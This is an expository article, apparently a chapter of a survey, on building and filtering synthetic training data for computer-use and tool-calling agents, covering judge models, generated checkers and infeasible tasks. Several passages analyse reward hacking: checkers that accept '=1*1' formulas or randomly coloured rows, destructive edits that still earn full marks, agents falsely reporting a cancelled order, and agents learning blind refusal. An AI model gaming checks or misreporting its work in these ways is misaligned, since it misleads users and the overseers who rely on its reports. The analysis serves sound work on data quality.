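Performing the task again doesn't make it more desirable. The outcome is still something the agent happened to reach while exploring, although the pipeline selects for tasks that sound natural. Repeating the task also requires a second run and an environment that the system can reset. Backward construction can get 91 examples from one long run, but replaying every part would take 91 more runs, so a developer would have to choose a few worth replaying.

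The replayed examples alone raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 30.4% to 57.4% on a test of multi-turn function calling. The study doesn't compare them with relabelled exploratory runs, so it doesn't show how much the second run contributed.

In a small experiment with GPT-4o mini, NNetNav trained one model on the relabelled runs and another on fresh attempts at the same instructions. The model trained on relabelled runs did better, scoring 7.2% against 6.0% on WebArena, a difference of about ten tasks, and 48% against 36% on eight MiniWoB++ tasks. This is probably because GPT-4o mini often failed when it tried to follow the instructions, and the paper mentions no check on those attempts. Fresh runs are worth collecting only if the agent is good enough to succeed and the system can tell whether it did.

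### When the agent usually succeeds

Su and colleagues designed backward construction around an agent that solved 12.4% of OSWorld, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.7% of the part that Yoon and colleagues reported. That model dates from September 2025, and the leading agents of late 2026 probably fail less often still. The two figures give a rough idea of how much the case for rewriting has changed:

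| | Agent that succeeds 12.4% of the time | Agent that succeeds 62.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs out of 100 | 12 | 63 |
| Failed runs that rewriting might save | 88 | 37 |
| Largest possible increase in usable runs | 8.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds | 33% | 95% |

The last row assumes that attempts are independent, which is too optimistic because an agent often fails at the same task for the same reason, and some generated tasks are impossible. Even so, trying again is now a serious alternative to rewriting the instruction. A successful second attempt gives an example of the task that the document suggested, which rewriting a failure does not.

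A strong agent's failures may also be harder to relabel. A weak agent's mistakes are often obvious, such as choosing the wrong source from a menu. A strong agent is more likely to complete a long task except for one cell or setting, and a labelling model that misses the omission will write an instruction that the run doesn't fulfil.

Rewriting is still useful when a developer can't use a strong agent, perhaps because the data must stay on the company's own machines. Murty and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B explore WebArena's sites, label its own runs and train on the resulting 302 examples. Its score rose from 1.0% to 5.3%, which is still low but shows that a model can learn something from its own relabelled runs. Rewriting also helps when another attempt is expensive or the software can't return to its starting state, as with messages on Slack's servers.

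Successful runs can be cut up too. One with 13 actions contains 91 sub-trajectories, and the short ones could help a small model that can't yet complete the whole task. With a strong agent, it would be reasonable to keep the original instruction for each successful run, add a few self-contained parts with new instructions, and retry the failures before relabelling any of them.

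## Filtering mismatched and low-quality examples

Even after retries and rewriting, some examples are bad, including those whose instructions overstate what the agent achieved. Developers remove them with a series of filters, starting with the ones that use the fewest resources so that the others have fewer examples to process. Checks for impossible tasks can run even earlier, before the agent attempts the task.

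### Broken records and simple rules

The first filter is a script that checks that each record loads, begins and ends with an observation, and contains only actions the agent can perform. Running it takes almost no compute. For reinforcement learning on CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues allow for some broken records by starting 20 attempts at each task and keeping the first 16 valid ones.

The next filter removes repeated states. Learn-by-Interact (Su et al.) deletes a step if its action and resulting observation are both the same as in the previous step. Such a repeat usually means that a click had no effect or the program had frozen. The rule is only safe if the observations are complete. For example, an accessibility tree can leave out the contents of a web page, so when an agent scrolls down twice, the second scroll might look as if it had no effect.

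The rule also misses loops. In one WebArena run, the agent had to find the items in the latest cancelled order. It opened the list of orders and then the order, but went back to the list and reopened the order twice more. No two consecutive steps were the same, so the rule deleted nothing. A stricter rule against returning to an earlier screen would catch this, but it would also reject runs in which the agent checks its work. In CUA-Gym's Shopify task, for instance, the agent reopened a product after editing it to confirm that the change had been saved.

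Discarding runs that exceed a step limit is another filter that takes little compute. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports 707 web runs that exceeded their step budget. Human annotators had labelled 94% of them as failures, so discarding them all would have lost only about 42 successes. This filter makes most sense when each run keeps its original instruction. If a model will rewrite the instructions, a run that reached the limit may still contain useful parts.

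### Learn-by-Interact's committee

Simple rules can't tell whether the actions fulfil the instruction. For this, Su and colleagues use a committee of two judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model receives the instruction, the trajectory and four criteria:

- **Aligned:** the actions accomplish the goal in the instruction.
- **Coherent:** each action makes sense given the screen before it, and the actions don't contradict each other.
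- **Natural:** a human user might plausibly do the task this way.
- **Reasonable:** the solution is not overcomplicated or oversimplified, and doesn't go back and forth between states.

Each model outputs a single yes or no covering all four criteria, and an example stays only if both outputs are yes. A single output is simple to process but doesn't show which criterion failed. A developer would want to know, because a new instruction could fix a misaligned example but not an incoherent one.

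| Benchmark | Examples before filtering | Examples after filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 41,237 | 10,232 | 25% |
| WebArena | 32,319 | 10,456 | 32% |
| OSWorld | 19,688 | 11,782 | 60% |
| Spider2-V | 21,525 | 10,169 | 47% |

The shares of examples kept may be poor evidence that the OSWorld examples were the best and the SWE-bench examples the worst. All four sets ended up with between 10,000 and 12,000 examples, although the largest had started out twice the size of the smallest, so Su and colleagues may have been aiming for about 10,000 per benchmark. They don't report how often the two models disagreed, how often a person would have agreed with the models, or how well an agent does when trained on the unfiltered examples.

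The committee rejected, for example, the spreadsheet run that detoured through the Solver. The run was aligned, but Su and colleagues explain that the detour ruled it out. Rejecting it lost little, because backward construction also produces a sub-trajectory with only the last four actions, which could pass on its own.

A filter that rejects every detour also removes examples of backing out of a wrong menu. This may be a drawback, because agents will sometimes open the wrong menu in real use and need to know how to recover.

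### How far to trust a judge

Yoon and colleagues tested MAGE's judge, GPT-5.4, against OSWorld's official checks. They gave the judge only the instruction and the last five screenshots, because earlier work had found that judges given whole trajectories overlook details and hallucinate.

The judge agreed with the official checks in 91 of 114 cases (79.8%). Agreement was 83% for Calc, 73% for Impress and 86% for Writer. With so few cases, the true overall rate could be from about 72% to 86%. Most disagreements were on tasks with several conditions, where the last screenshots didn't show every change. MAGE's training runs average between 28 and 41 steps, so an early edit on another slide could easily be out of view by the end.

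A judge could reach much of an 80% agreement rate without being able to tell successful runs from failed ones. MAGE's trained agents complete about 40% of the tasks for these three programs. If the tested runs succeeded at a similar rate, a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed about 60% of the time.

Some of the 23 disagreements, however, may come from errors in the official checks. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every run that the scripts passed was a real success, but two annotators agreed that 34 runs the scripts marked as failures were valid. In one, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another, the agent put a new column in position D, but the script checked only column C.

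Human labels aren't fully reliable either. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested 12 judge models on more than 1,300 web trajectories that experts had labelled for success, side effects and unnecessary repetition. Judges given simpler descriptions of a run could agree with the experts more often than earlier methods had, which gives some support to showing a judge less. But when an expert working on *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* rechecked 30 of the runs labelled as successes, 8 turned out to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and it chose a mattress pictured in a mobile screenshot. A judge that correctly failed this run would have been marked wrong. The sample is small, so the true error rate among the success labels could be from 14% to 44%.

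The same paper compared a judge with people on two questions, whether the agent succeeded and whether it worked well along the way. Agreement was lower on the second question in all three test settings. Three of the four criteria used by Learn-by-Interact's committee (coherent, natural and reasonable) are about how the agent worked, so the committee is probably least reliable on these.

*ANCHOR* (2026), which describes another method for generating desktop trajectories, reports a higher figure. People checked 100 trajectories after its judge had filtered them and agreed with the judge on 87 (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%). If all 100 had passed the filter, the judge is wrong about roughly one in eight of the examples it keeps, although the paper describes most of these disagreements as minor, borderline cases.

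Wrong verdicts do more harm in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. Suppose an agent fails a task five times and the judge wrongly passes one attempt. If all five verdicts had been correct, MAGE would have dropped the group. Instead, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4 (ignoring the small bonus for speed). The wrongly passed attempt gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, so training strongly reinforces a failure. If a judge passes a quarter of failed attempts, it will pass at least one attempt in 76% of groups where all five failed. Wang and colleagues cite ZeroGUI, an earlier system that used judge models, as evidence that false passes destabilise training.

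### What a second judge adds

Suppose that 40% of the examples are good, and that a judge accepts 85% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 examples, it accepts 3,400 good and 1,500 bad, so 69% of the accepted examples are good. More generally, let $g$ be the share of good examples, and let $a$ and $b$ be the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad ones. If $k$ judges make independent errors and all of them must agree, the share of accepted examples that are good is:

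$$\frac{g\,a^k}{g\,a^k + (1-g)\,b^k}$$

A second judge raises the share to 89%, but the pair rejects 28% of the good examples, compared with 15% for one judge. The benefit shrinks if both judges tend to make the same mistakes:

| Filter | Good examples kept, of 4,000 | Bad examples kept, of 6,000 | Share of kept examples that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3,400 | 1,500 | 69% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 2,890 | 375 | 89% |
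| Two judges, correlation of 0.5 | 3,145 | 938 | 77% |
| Two judges, identical errors | 3,400 | 1,500 | 69% |

In Learn-by-Interact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, wrote the new instructions and then served as a judge on the committee. If it misread a screen when writing an instruction, it may well misread the same screen when judging the example. Gemini would then be the only real check on that kind of error, and the result would be closer to the table's first row than to its second.

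Using models from different companies should help. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled 150 trajectories and disagreed on 74, which suggests that their errors often differ. They would probably disagree less often on a yes-or-no question, because in this study they had to choose among several categories and explanations.

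The quality of the examples before filtering matters as much as the number of judges, so a better agent improves the filtered data even if the filter stays the same. If only 12.4% of attempts succeed, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, only 32% of the attempts that the judge in this example accepts would be good. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate of 62.7% on part of the same benchmark, 85% would be good.

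### Writing a program to check the result

An executable verifier doesn't have to interpret screenshots, but writing each one by hand, as OSWorld's developers did, is too slow for tens of thousands of generated tasks. CUA-Gym therefore has models write the checkers too:

1. A model writes the instruction and a longer description of the files and the correct result.
2. A second model, the Generator, writes two scripts. One creates the starting state on a virtual machine, and the other builds the correct final state on a second machine.
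3. A third model, the Discriminator, writes a checker that gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. It can inspect both machines but can't read the Generator's scripts.
4. The system runs the checker on both machines. It must give the starting state exactly 0 and the correct final state exactly 1. The system also scans the checker's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as giving points just because a file exists.
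5. If any test fails, the Discriminator sends feedback and the models try again, for up to five rounds.

The Generator and the Discriminator are separate because Wang and colleagues found that a single model tended to write checkers that tested for the model's own way of building the solution. These checkers could give a low score to an agent that did the task differently.

The loop catches some plain mistakes. One task was to add an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to a budget spreadsheet. The Generator gave both scenarios the pessimistic values, and the checker scored this solution only 0.65. The Generator then corrected the values, and the solution passed in the second round.

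Tasks that pass the loop go through two more filters. First, several models from different companies vote on each task, which removed about 3,100. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the remaining tasks, and both the checker and a judge model score each attempt. If the two scores differ too much, the checker goes back for revision. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, which were apparently impossible or too easy. The final 32,112 tasks are 88% of those that passed the loop. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed the loop.

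The reported cost estimate is about 43 cents per accepted task, or nearly $14,000 for the whole set. It probably leaves out Claude's trial attempts, because it includes only 10,000 input tokens per task, and a single attempt with screenshots could use more. AgentTrek's judge costs about a third of a cent per attempt. A checker can be reused, however, so with 16 attempts per task the cost falls below three cents per attempt, including task creation.

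### How a checker can reward the wrong thing

CUA-Gym tests each checker only on the untouched starting state and one correct solution. An agent can produce many other end states, which the checker may score incorrectly.

One of the four tasks that Wang and colleagues present as representative has a checker that can accept wrong answers. The agent must copy 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, recalculate each amount in dollars, and colour yellow the six rows where the original figure is wrong. The published checker gives full credit for the colouring if exactly six rows are yellow, whichever rows they are. It also accepts any formula with a multiplication sign in the recalculation column, so `=1*1` in every row would pass.

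The same checker can also penalise good work. An agent could sensibly colour the rows with conditional formatting, a rule that makes a row yellow whenever the two amounts differ. But the checker detects only colours applied directly to cells, so it would find no yellow rows and give no credit. An agent trained on this task would learn that colouring six random rows scores higher than writing a rule that finds the errors.

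Both models can also make the same mistake. In openpyxl, the code library that CUA-Gym uses to read spreadsheets, setting `showDropDown` to true hides a drop-down list's arrow. If the Generator and the Discriminator both assumed that true shows the arrow, the "correct" solution would have a hidden arrow, the checker would approve it, and agents would be rewarded for hiding arrows that users had asked to see. Separating the models' files doesn't prevent errors like this, and a second judge doesn't help if it misreads the same screens. To address this one, Wang and colleagues list it with other known pitfalls in notes that both models read.

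Finally, the checkers examine only the end state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that produces the same result. An agent could delete a table, retype it, and still get full marks.

In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts inspected 160 runs and agreed with the generated checkers on 82.5% of them, and on 78.0% of those from OSWorld. This is about as good as MAGE's judge, although the two studies used different standards for comparison. A checker program is consistent, but it can repeat the same mistake every time. Developers should therefore test generated checkers on deliberate near misses, such as six wrong rows colored yellow, and on correct solutions that use another method.

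Imperfect checkers can still support useful training. Wang and colleagues first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks. The model's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.5% to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with a judge's verdicts as rewards, so the results don't show how much the checkers contributed.

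### Checking a sample by hand

Having people check every example is too expensive, but they can check a sample to see how well the automatic filters work. The sample should include rejected examples as well as accepted ones, so that it shows how many good examples the filters removed as well as how many bad ones they let through. The good examples that were removed may come mostly from harder tasks, so losing them can make the remaining set too easy.

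In the worked example with one judge, a person who checked 100 accepted examples would find about 69 good ones. Among 100 rejected examples, about 12 would be good. The judge accepts 49% of all examples, so the overall share of good ones is:

$$0.49 \times 0.69 + 0.51 \times 0.12 \approx 0.40$$

We can calculate the judge's acceptance rates from the same figures. For example, it accepts $0.49 \times 0.69 / 0.40$, or about 85%, of the good examples. A developer can use these rates to estimate whether a second judge would be worth the extra losses.

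*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a sensible way to divide up the work. People reviewed all 74 trajectories on which the two models had disagreed, plus a random 30 of the 76 on which they had agreed. The second group matters because reviewers could find errors that both models had made only among those trajectories.

The reviewers also recorded why a run had failed. The agent may have made a mistake, the checker may have rejected a valid result, or the task may have been impossible. A developer can discard or relabel runs in which the agent made a mistake, but must fix a faulty checker before using it to score more attempts.

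## Invented and impossible tasks

Some attempts fail because the task is impossible. The model that writes tasks usually sees only one page of a manual or one screen of the program, so it has to guess what the rest contains, and some of its guesses are wrong. Attempts at an impossible task waste computing time, and if a judge model mistakenly passes one, the agent trains on a failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

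### What can be wrong with a task

The tasks in this table are illustrations:

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The program lacks the feature | Cancel a Prime membership in WebArena's test shop | Amazon's help pages describe memberships, but the test shop has none |
| Only another version has the feature | Store a part's wall thickness in a variable set in FreeCAD 0.21 | Variable sets arrived in FreeCAD 1.0 |
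| Only another type of account has the feature | Use a paid Slack feature in a free workspace | The help page describes it, but the workspace doesn't offer it |
| A file or object is missing | Add a trend line to the sales chart in a new spreadsheet | There is no chart |
| The instruction is too vague | Make the slide look more professional | Two judges could reasonably disagree about any result |
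| Nobody would want the result | Rotate the word "Test" by 37 degrees on an empty slide | The task is possible but pointless |

*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026), a study of how new software releases affect agents, describes the change behind the FreeCAD example. In version 0.21 of this design program, a user could make the wall thickness reusable by putting it in a named spreadsheet cell. The instruction "Make the wall thickness a value I can reuse" therefore works in both versions, while one that names the variable set works only in the newer version. Stating the goal instead of the method prevents some version problems, but not those where the older program can't produce the result.

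If a task needs an object that is missing, a setup task or a prepared file can often supply it easily. Pointless tasks are harder to catch because they pass every feasibility test.

### How common these faults are

Yoon and colleagues break down their inspection of 150 MAGE tasks by program:

| Program | Useful | Feasible | Checkable from screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
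| Impress | 43 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Writer | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| All three | 93.3% | 84.0% | 100% |

With 150 tasks, the true feasible share could be from 77% to 89%, so the differences between the programs mean little. Yoon and colleagues don't report how many tasks were both useful and feasible, but the number must be between 116 and 126 (77% to 84%).

The figure for usefulness is probably too high. A task counted as useful if it matched "a meaningful operation that a real user may perform", so hiding an empty column could pass because people do hide columns. The conditions were also favourable, since MAGE's prompt is strict and the inspection covered only three office programs, where many tasks need only a blank document. GIMP tasks often need a picture, and Slack tasks depend on permissions, so their rates may be worse.

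Other pipelines give only indirect estimates. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) had an agent try out tasks on WebArena's self-hosted websites and discarded 403 that it couldn't complete. That was about 11% or 12% of the tasks, depending on whether the dataset's total of 3,422 unique tasks includes those 403. *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) measured the method behind ToolBench, a dataset for agents that call functions. In this method, a model writes a request and an agent then searches for calls that fulfil it. The search succeeded for 63.8% of requests. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had a model propose tasks after seeing the effect of a single action on a website, and the agent completed only 47.4% of them as written.

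| Pipeline | What counts as a bad task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | A person judged it infeasible | 16% |
| Go-Browse | A strong agent failed up to three times | 11–12% |
| ToolBench's method | The agent's search found no solution | 36% |
| SynthAgent, tasks as first written | The agent failed or ran out of steps | 53% |

Only MAGE's figure measures feasibility directly. The others count an agent's failures, so they include tasks that were possible but too hard and leave out impossible tasks that a judge wrongly passed. A developer who uses a careful prompt should probably expect at least one in ten generated tasks to be impossible.

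### Trying each task first

Go-Browse tests each task on the WebArena site itself before collecting most of its training runs. It keeps a map of the pages it has found. At each page, agents look for links to new pages and propose tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries each task up to three times. If a GPT-4o judge passes an attempt, Go-Browse keeps the task, and two smaller models make a total of eight more attempts. Half start on the page where the task was proposed and half on the site's front page.

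Gandhi and Neubig estimate that the check avoided about 3,200 attempts by the smaller models and reduced the number of steps by 13%. It may have cost more than it saved, because Claude, a much more expensive model, made as many as 1,209 attempts at the 403 rejected tasks. The check costs little extra for a good task, since Claude's successful attempt goes into the training data.

The check also rejects tasks that are possible but hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 45.4% of WebArena's own tasks. At that rate, it would fail three times in a row on 16% of feasible tasks, assuming the attempts are independent. Go-Browse's tasks are probably easier because Claude starts on the right page, but some of the 403 were surely possible.

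More attempts would rescue some of these hard tasks, but they also give the judge more chances to pass an impossible one. The last column below assumes a judge that passes a quarter of failed attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Feasible tasks that the agent never completes | Impossible tasks that the judge passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 58% |
| 5 | 5% | 76% |

Using a stronger agent is better than allowing more attempts. If the agent succeeded on 90% of feasible tasks, a single attempt would lose only 10% of them and keep false passes at 25%.

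### Allowing only functions that work

A developer can instead test each function once, then allow only tasks that use functions that passed. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 182 desktop programs that AI agents wrote as practice environments. While building each program, the agents also write a manual of its functions. A model turns the manual into test cases, and another agent runs them with a mouse and keyboard.

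The results go into a *function tree*. Each leaf describes one function, where to find it, its limits, and the test step that showed it working. The task writer can't use functions that failed or that no test reached. A further check rejects tasks with an unsuitable starting file or an end state that the program can't reach.

The programs passed an average of 91.5% of their tests. The rest failed even though agents had written the manual alongside the code and then checked the code against it. Some of these failures may have been the testing agent's mistakes, but the failures are still a good reason not to rely on a manual alone.

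Functions that work separately may not work together. For example, a spreadsheet program may be able to merge cells and sort rows, but not sort rows that contain merged cells. The tree also leaves out any working function that the testing agent couldn't operate, so it tends to exclude the functions agents most need training on.

Jin and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on runs from these programs. On 244 OSWorld tasks, the share it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. This result reflects the whole pipeline, including the programs' variety, so it doesn't show how much the function tree helped.

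### Changing the task during the attempt

SynthAgent keeps a faulty task and repairs it while the agent is working. It calls for a revision in three situations:

- The task refers to something that isn't there, such as a product the shop doesn't sell.
- The task lacks a detail that the agent can't work out, such as a username.
- The agent is stuck, because three actions in a row had no effect or it has gone round the same loop twice.

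A model then fills in the missing details, adjusts the task to what is on the screen, or simplifies it, while staying close to the original purpose. If the task was to buy a red kettle and the shop has only black ones, the new task might be to buy a black one. SynthAgent makes this change during the run, so the agent can still work towards the new goal, whereas Learn-by-Interact rewrites the instruction only after the run ends.

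The full method completed 96.5% of its tasks, revising each task twice on average. Revision raised the cost per run from 9 cents to 13 cents but lowered the cost per completed task from about 19 cents to 13.5 cents. Revising only when there is a problem seems important. Explorer, an earlier system that revises the task at every step, changed each task 8.6 times on average, and 68% of its runs reached the step limit.

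A revision can replace a task with an easier one, so the 96.5% figure doesn't measure how many of the original tasks the method fixed. GPT-4.1 also wrote, attempted and revised the tasks and judged the results, so its errors could easily go unnoticed.

Revision creates mismatches too. An agent that spent six steps looking for red kettles has a record full of actions that make no sense for the final task. SynthAgent therefore has a model delete unnecessary steps afterwards, or occasionally reorder them. To test both parts, Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on four versions of the data:

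| Tasks revised | Trajectories cleaned | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15.9% |
| No | Yes | 15.9% |
| Yes | No | 16.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 20.8% |

Revision helped much more when the model also cleaned up the records. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 226 tasks, which would mean the full method solved only 11 more tasks than the version without revision. Some of that difference could be chance.

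### Requiring tasks to work in every release

Wu and colleagues wanted to compare four releases of each of six desktop programs fairly, so they needed tasks that would work in all four. An agent wrote tasks from official tutorials and community discussions that stated the result but not the method. The agent then had to produce a correct file and a program to check it. The researchers excluded any task whose result was impossible in at least one release.

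An agent's failure is a poor test of whether a task is possible. In QGIS, a mapping program, an agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP, using intervals of equal width. The task was possible in both version 3.10 and version 3.44, but with 3.10 the agent failed after 33 turns because it had to build eleven intervals through a long series of poorly documented calls. With 3.44, which has a single operation for this, it succeeded in 11 turns.

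The agent that writes the tasks may use separate code libraries to produce the correct file, so the file's existence doesn't always show that someone could make it with the program's own commands.

For training data, the rule makes sense if users have a mix of versions. If they all have the newest version, the rule removes tasks about the newest features, which an agent is least likely to have learned already. In that case, it would be better to record the version and account type with each task and test the task only with that version and account type.

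### Running the calls before writing the request

Agents that call functions allow a more radical solution. The pipeline can build a working sequence of calls first and write the user's request last. ToolGrad does this in rounds:

1. It draws 50 functions at random from a library of thousands.
2. A model proposes up to three that could extend the sequence so far.
3. Agents call these functions and report what happened.
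4. A model chooses the most useful successful call and adds it to the sequence.
5. A model rewrites the user's request and the final answer to fit the longer sequence.

After ten rounds, the result is one training example. Zhou and colleagues compared the procedure with ToolBench's:

| | Request first (ToolBench) | Calls first (ToolGrad) |
|---|---|---|
| Share that passed | 63.8% | 99.8% |
| Function calls in the solution | 2.1 | 3.4 |
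| Function calls made while searching | 34.3 | 20.0 |
| Calls to a language model | 64.5 | 63.9 |

ToolGrad's 99.8% pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because an example fails only if no function responds successfully in any of the ten rounds. That happened once in 500 examples. The pass rate doesn't show that the request is sensible or that the calls fulfil it completely. The model that writes the request could overstate what the calls achieved.

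Zhou and Du (2026), in a later summary of *ToolGrad*, report that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the 500 examples scored 83.1 on a test of single-turn function calling. That was 6.3 points higher than the same model scored without this training, and almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.2.

In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) plan a sequence of functions before running it. Their pipeline, SyntheticAgentTraceQA, starts with a template such as "identify something, retrieve data about it, analyse the data". A search fills each step with a function whose inputs match the earlier outputs. One sequence might identify a company, retrieve its financial statement and calculate its growth. The pipeline then runs the sequence with values from the available data, and a model checks the result. A model writes requests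 for the sequence only after this check. It writes three, ranging from one that gives every detail to one that leaves much for the agent to infer.

Of 3,203 sequences, 2,587 (80.8%) were valid. Nearly a fifth failed even though their functions had seemed compatible, so running them was worthwhile. Ouajdi and colleagues report a valid share of 15% for Toucan, a pipeline that writes requests first, and a cost of 12 cents per accepted example, compared with 5 cents for their own pipeline. The pipelines differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be due to the order of the steps.

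This approach makes tasks more feasible but possibly less realistic. The requests come from functions that happen to fit together, and a sequence of functions can run perfectly without serving any purpose a user would have. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their requests may not reflect how people express what they want. Ouajdi and colleagues report a realism score of 9.85 out of 10, compared with 9.35 for Toucan. However, a language model gave both scores, and its approval of requests that other models wrote is weak evidence about real users.

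The method is also harder to apply to desktop programs. A function's description lists its inputs and outputs, so a search can use them to find functions that might follow one another. A button has no such description, and whether it works may depend on what the user has selected.

### Keeping some impossible tasks

Users will make impossible requests no matter how clean the training data are. When a customer asks to cancel an order that has already arrived, an agent trained only on feasible tasks may take some other action, such as starting a return, or falsely report that it has cancelled the order.

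Some agents have no action for reporting failure. In the setup that Yoon and colleagues used, UI-TARS can end a run only by marking the task as complete, while EvoCUA can report either "success" or "failure". Go-Browse's agent can report that a request is infeasible, but its training data contain only successful runs on tasks that passed the feasibility check. The agent therefore probably saw few, if any, examples of when to report infeasibility.

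*Trajectory2Task* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) creates impossible tasks on purpose. Its setting is a simulated shop where an agent serves customers by calling functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the shop and produces a working series of calls, from which a model writes a customer's request. For some tasks, the model writes a request that the agent must not or cannot fulfil. For example, the shop's policy forbids cancelling an order for someone who hasn't proved their identity, although the functions allow it, and no available function can cancel an order that has been delivered.

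Each impossible task comes with a reason, a set of required actions $R$ and a set of forbidden actions $F$. If $A$ is the set of actions the agent took, it succeeds when:

$$R \subseteq A \quad\text{and}\quad F \cap A = \varnothing$$

For the delivered order, the agent must look up the status and must not try to cancel the order. Requiring the lookup prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing without checking.

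Wang and colleagues had a strong model attempt the tasks and trained smaller models on the attempts that passed. They report consistent improvements on impossible, ambiguous and changing requests, and better results with functions from other domains. This is encouraging, but the score doesn't directly measure false reports of success. An agent could look up the delivered order, leave it unchanged, and then tell the customer it had cancelled the order. It would still meet both conditions in the example unless the required actions also covered the reply.

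SyntheticAgentTraceQA's results give some reason to worry that training only on successes makes a model answer much more often without making it much more accurate. After training, a nine-billion-parameter model gave a final answer to 86.0% of test requests, up from 53.5%, but the share of numbers that matched the reference answers rose only from 5.9% to 8.3%. These figures don't measure how often the model made false reports, because the matching rule is strict about the order of the numbers and all the test requests were answerable.

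Labeling every task that an agent fails as impossible would train it to give up on hard tasks that are feasible. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible and that an agent completes 60% of its attempts at the others. After three independent attempts at each task, it would have failed every attempt at all the impossible tasks and at 6.4% of the feasible ones. More than a third of the tasks it never completed would therefore be feasible.

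A safer method is to start with a task that works and remove something it needs. For example, a developer could pair a request to hide the salary column with two spreadsheets, one with that column and one without. Since the wording is the same, the agent has to look at the spreadsheet to tell whether the request is possible.

The set shouldn't contain too many impossible tasks, especially in reinforcement learning with a weak agent. MAGE's small agents succeeded in about 22% of their practice attempts in VS Code. Suppose an agent completes feasible tasks at that rate and gets the same reward for correctly refusing an impossible one. Refusing every task would then earn more reward than attempting every task if more than 18% of the set were impossible. Requiring the agent to check first makes blind refusal less rewarding, but an agent could still learn to check and then refuse every time.

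## Narrow coverage and drift

A training set can leave out most of what the software does, even if every task is feasible and every trajectory is correct. It may be narrow from the start, or it may drift away from real use as developers repeatedly generate and filter tasks.

### Why coverage is narrow

A manual usually explains one function per section, so a model that reads one section at a time tends to write tasks about single functions. Preparing a monthly report might involve sorting a table, making a chart and changing the page layout, but no single section describes doing all three together.

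Tutorials describe complete tasks, but mostly in popular software. In *Explorer*, Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept that tutorials cover common daily tasks well, but criticize the resulting data for covering few websites and subject areas and including few tasks that involve looking something up. AgentTrek's data, for instance, come from only 127 sites.

The model that writes the tasks can also narrow their coverage. In their Self-Instruct paper, Wang and colleagues warn that language models do best on what appears often in their training text. They therefore expect most of their method's gains to be on common kinds of task, and think it may be brittle with uncommon or creative instructions, though they didn't test this. Giving the model a manual page about a rare function should help, but the model still chooses what to do with the function and may pick a common task, such as charting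 monthly sales.

*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this repetition. Its system, InSTA, used Llama 3.1 70B to write one task for each of 146,746 websites, given only the site's address. The model then sorted the tasks into about 8,700 categories. The 12 largest, which included article search, news search and recipe search, had more than 1,600 tasks each, so they made up at least 13% of the set. Of all the categories, 89% had fewer than the average of 16.9 tasks.

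Part of this imbalance reflects the web, which has a lot of news and recipes, and some categories overlap. The prompt probably contributed too, because it ruled out tasks that need an account or change anything on the site, and many of its sample tasks begin with "Find" or "Retrieve".

### Measuring coverage

The most direct measure is the share of functions that the tasks exercise:

$$C = \frac{\text{functions exercised}}{\text{functions in the software}}$$

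The list of functions can come from the manual's sections or from a tested inventory like SoftwareGym's function tree. MAGE's 100 GIMP tasks cover at most 5% of the manual's sections. Counting the functions used in the trajectories is better than counting those mentioned in the instructions, since an agent may complete a task in a way the task's writer didn't expect.

This measure treats every function as equally important. Suppose 20 of a program's 200 functions account for 80% of use. Tasks that exercise only those 20 would score 10%, while tasks that exercise only the other 180 would score 90%. A developer with usage data can weight each function by how often people use it, which would change the two scores to 80% and 20%. Neither version shows whether the tasks combine functions in the ways users do.

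Counting verbs and objects requires no list of functions. Wang and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to find each instruction's main verb and its first direct object. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the instructions. Such counts quickly show whether half the tasks are about creating charts, but they leave out instructions without this verb-object structure, and only 26,559 of the 52,445 instructions had it. They also don't distinguish a simple pie chart from a complicated combination of bars and lines, because both count as "create a chart".

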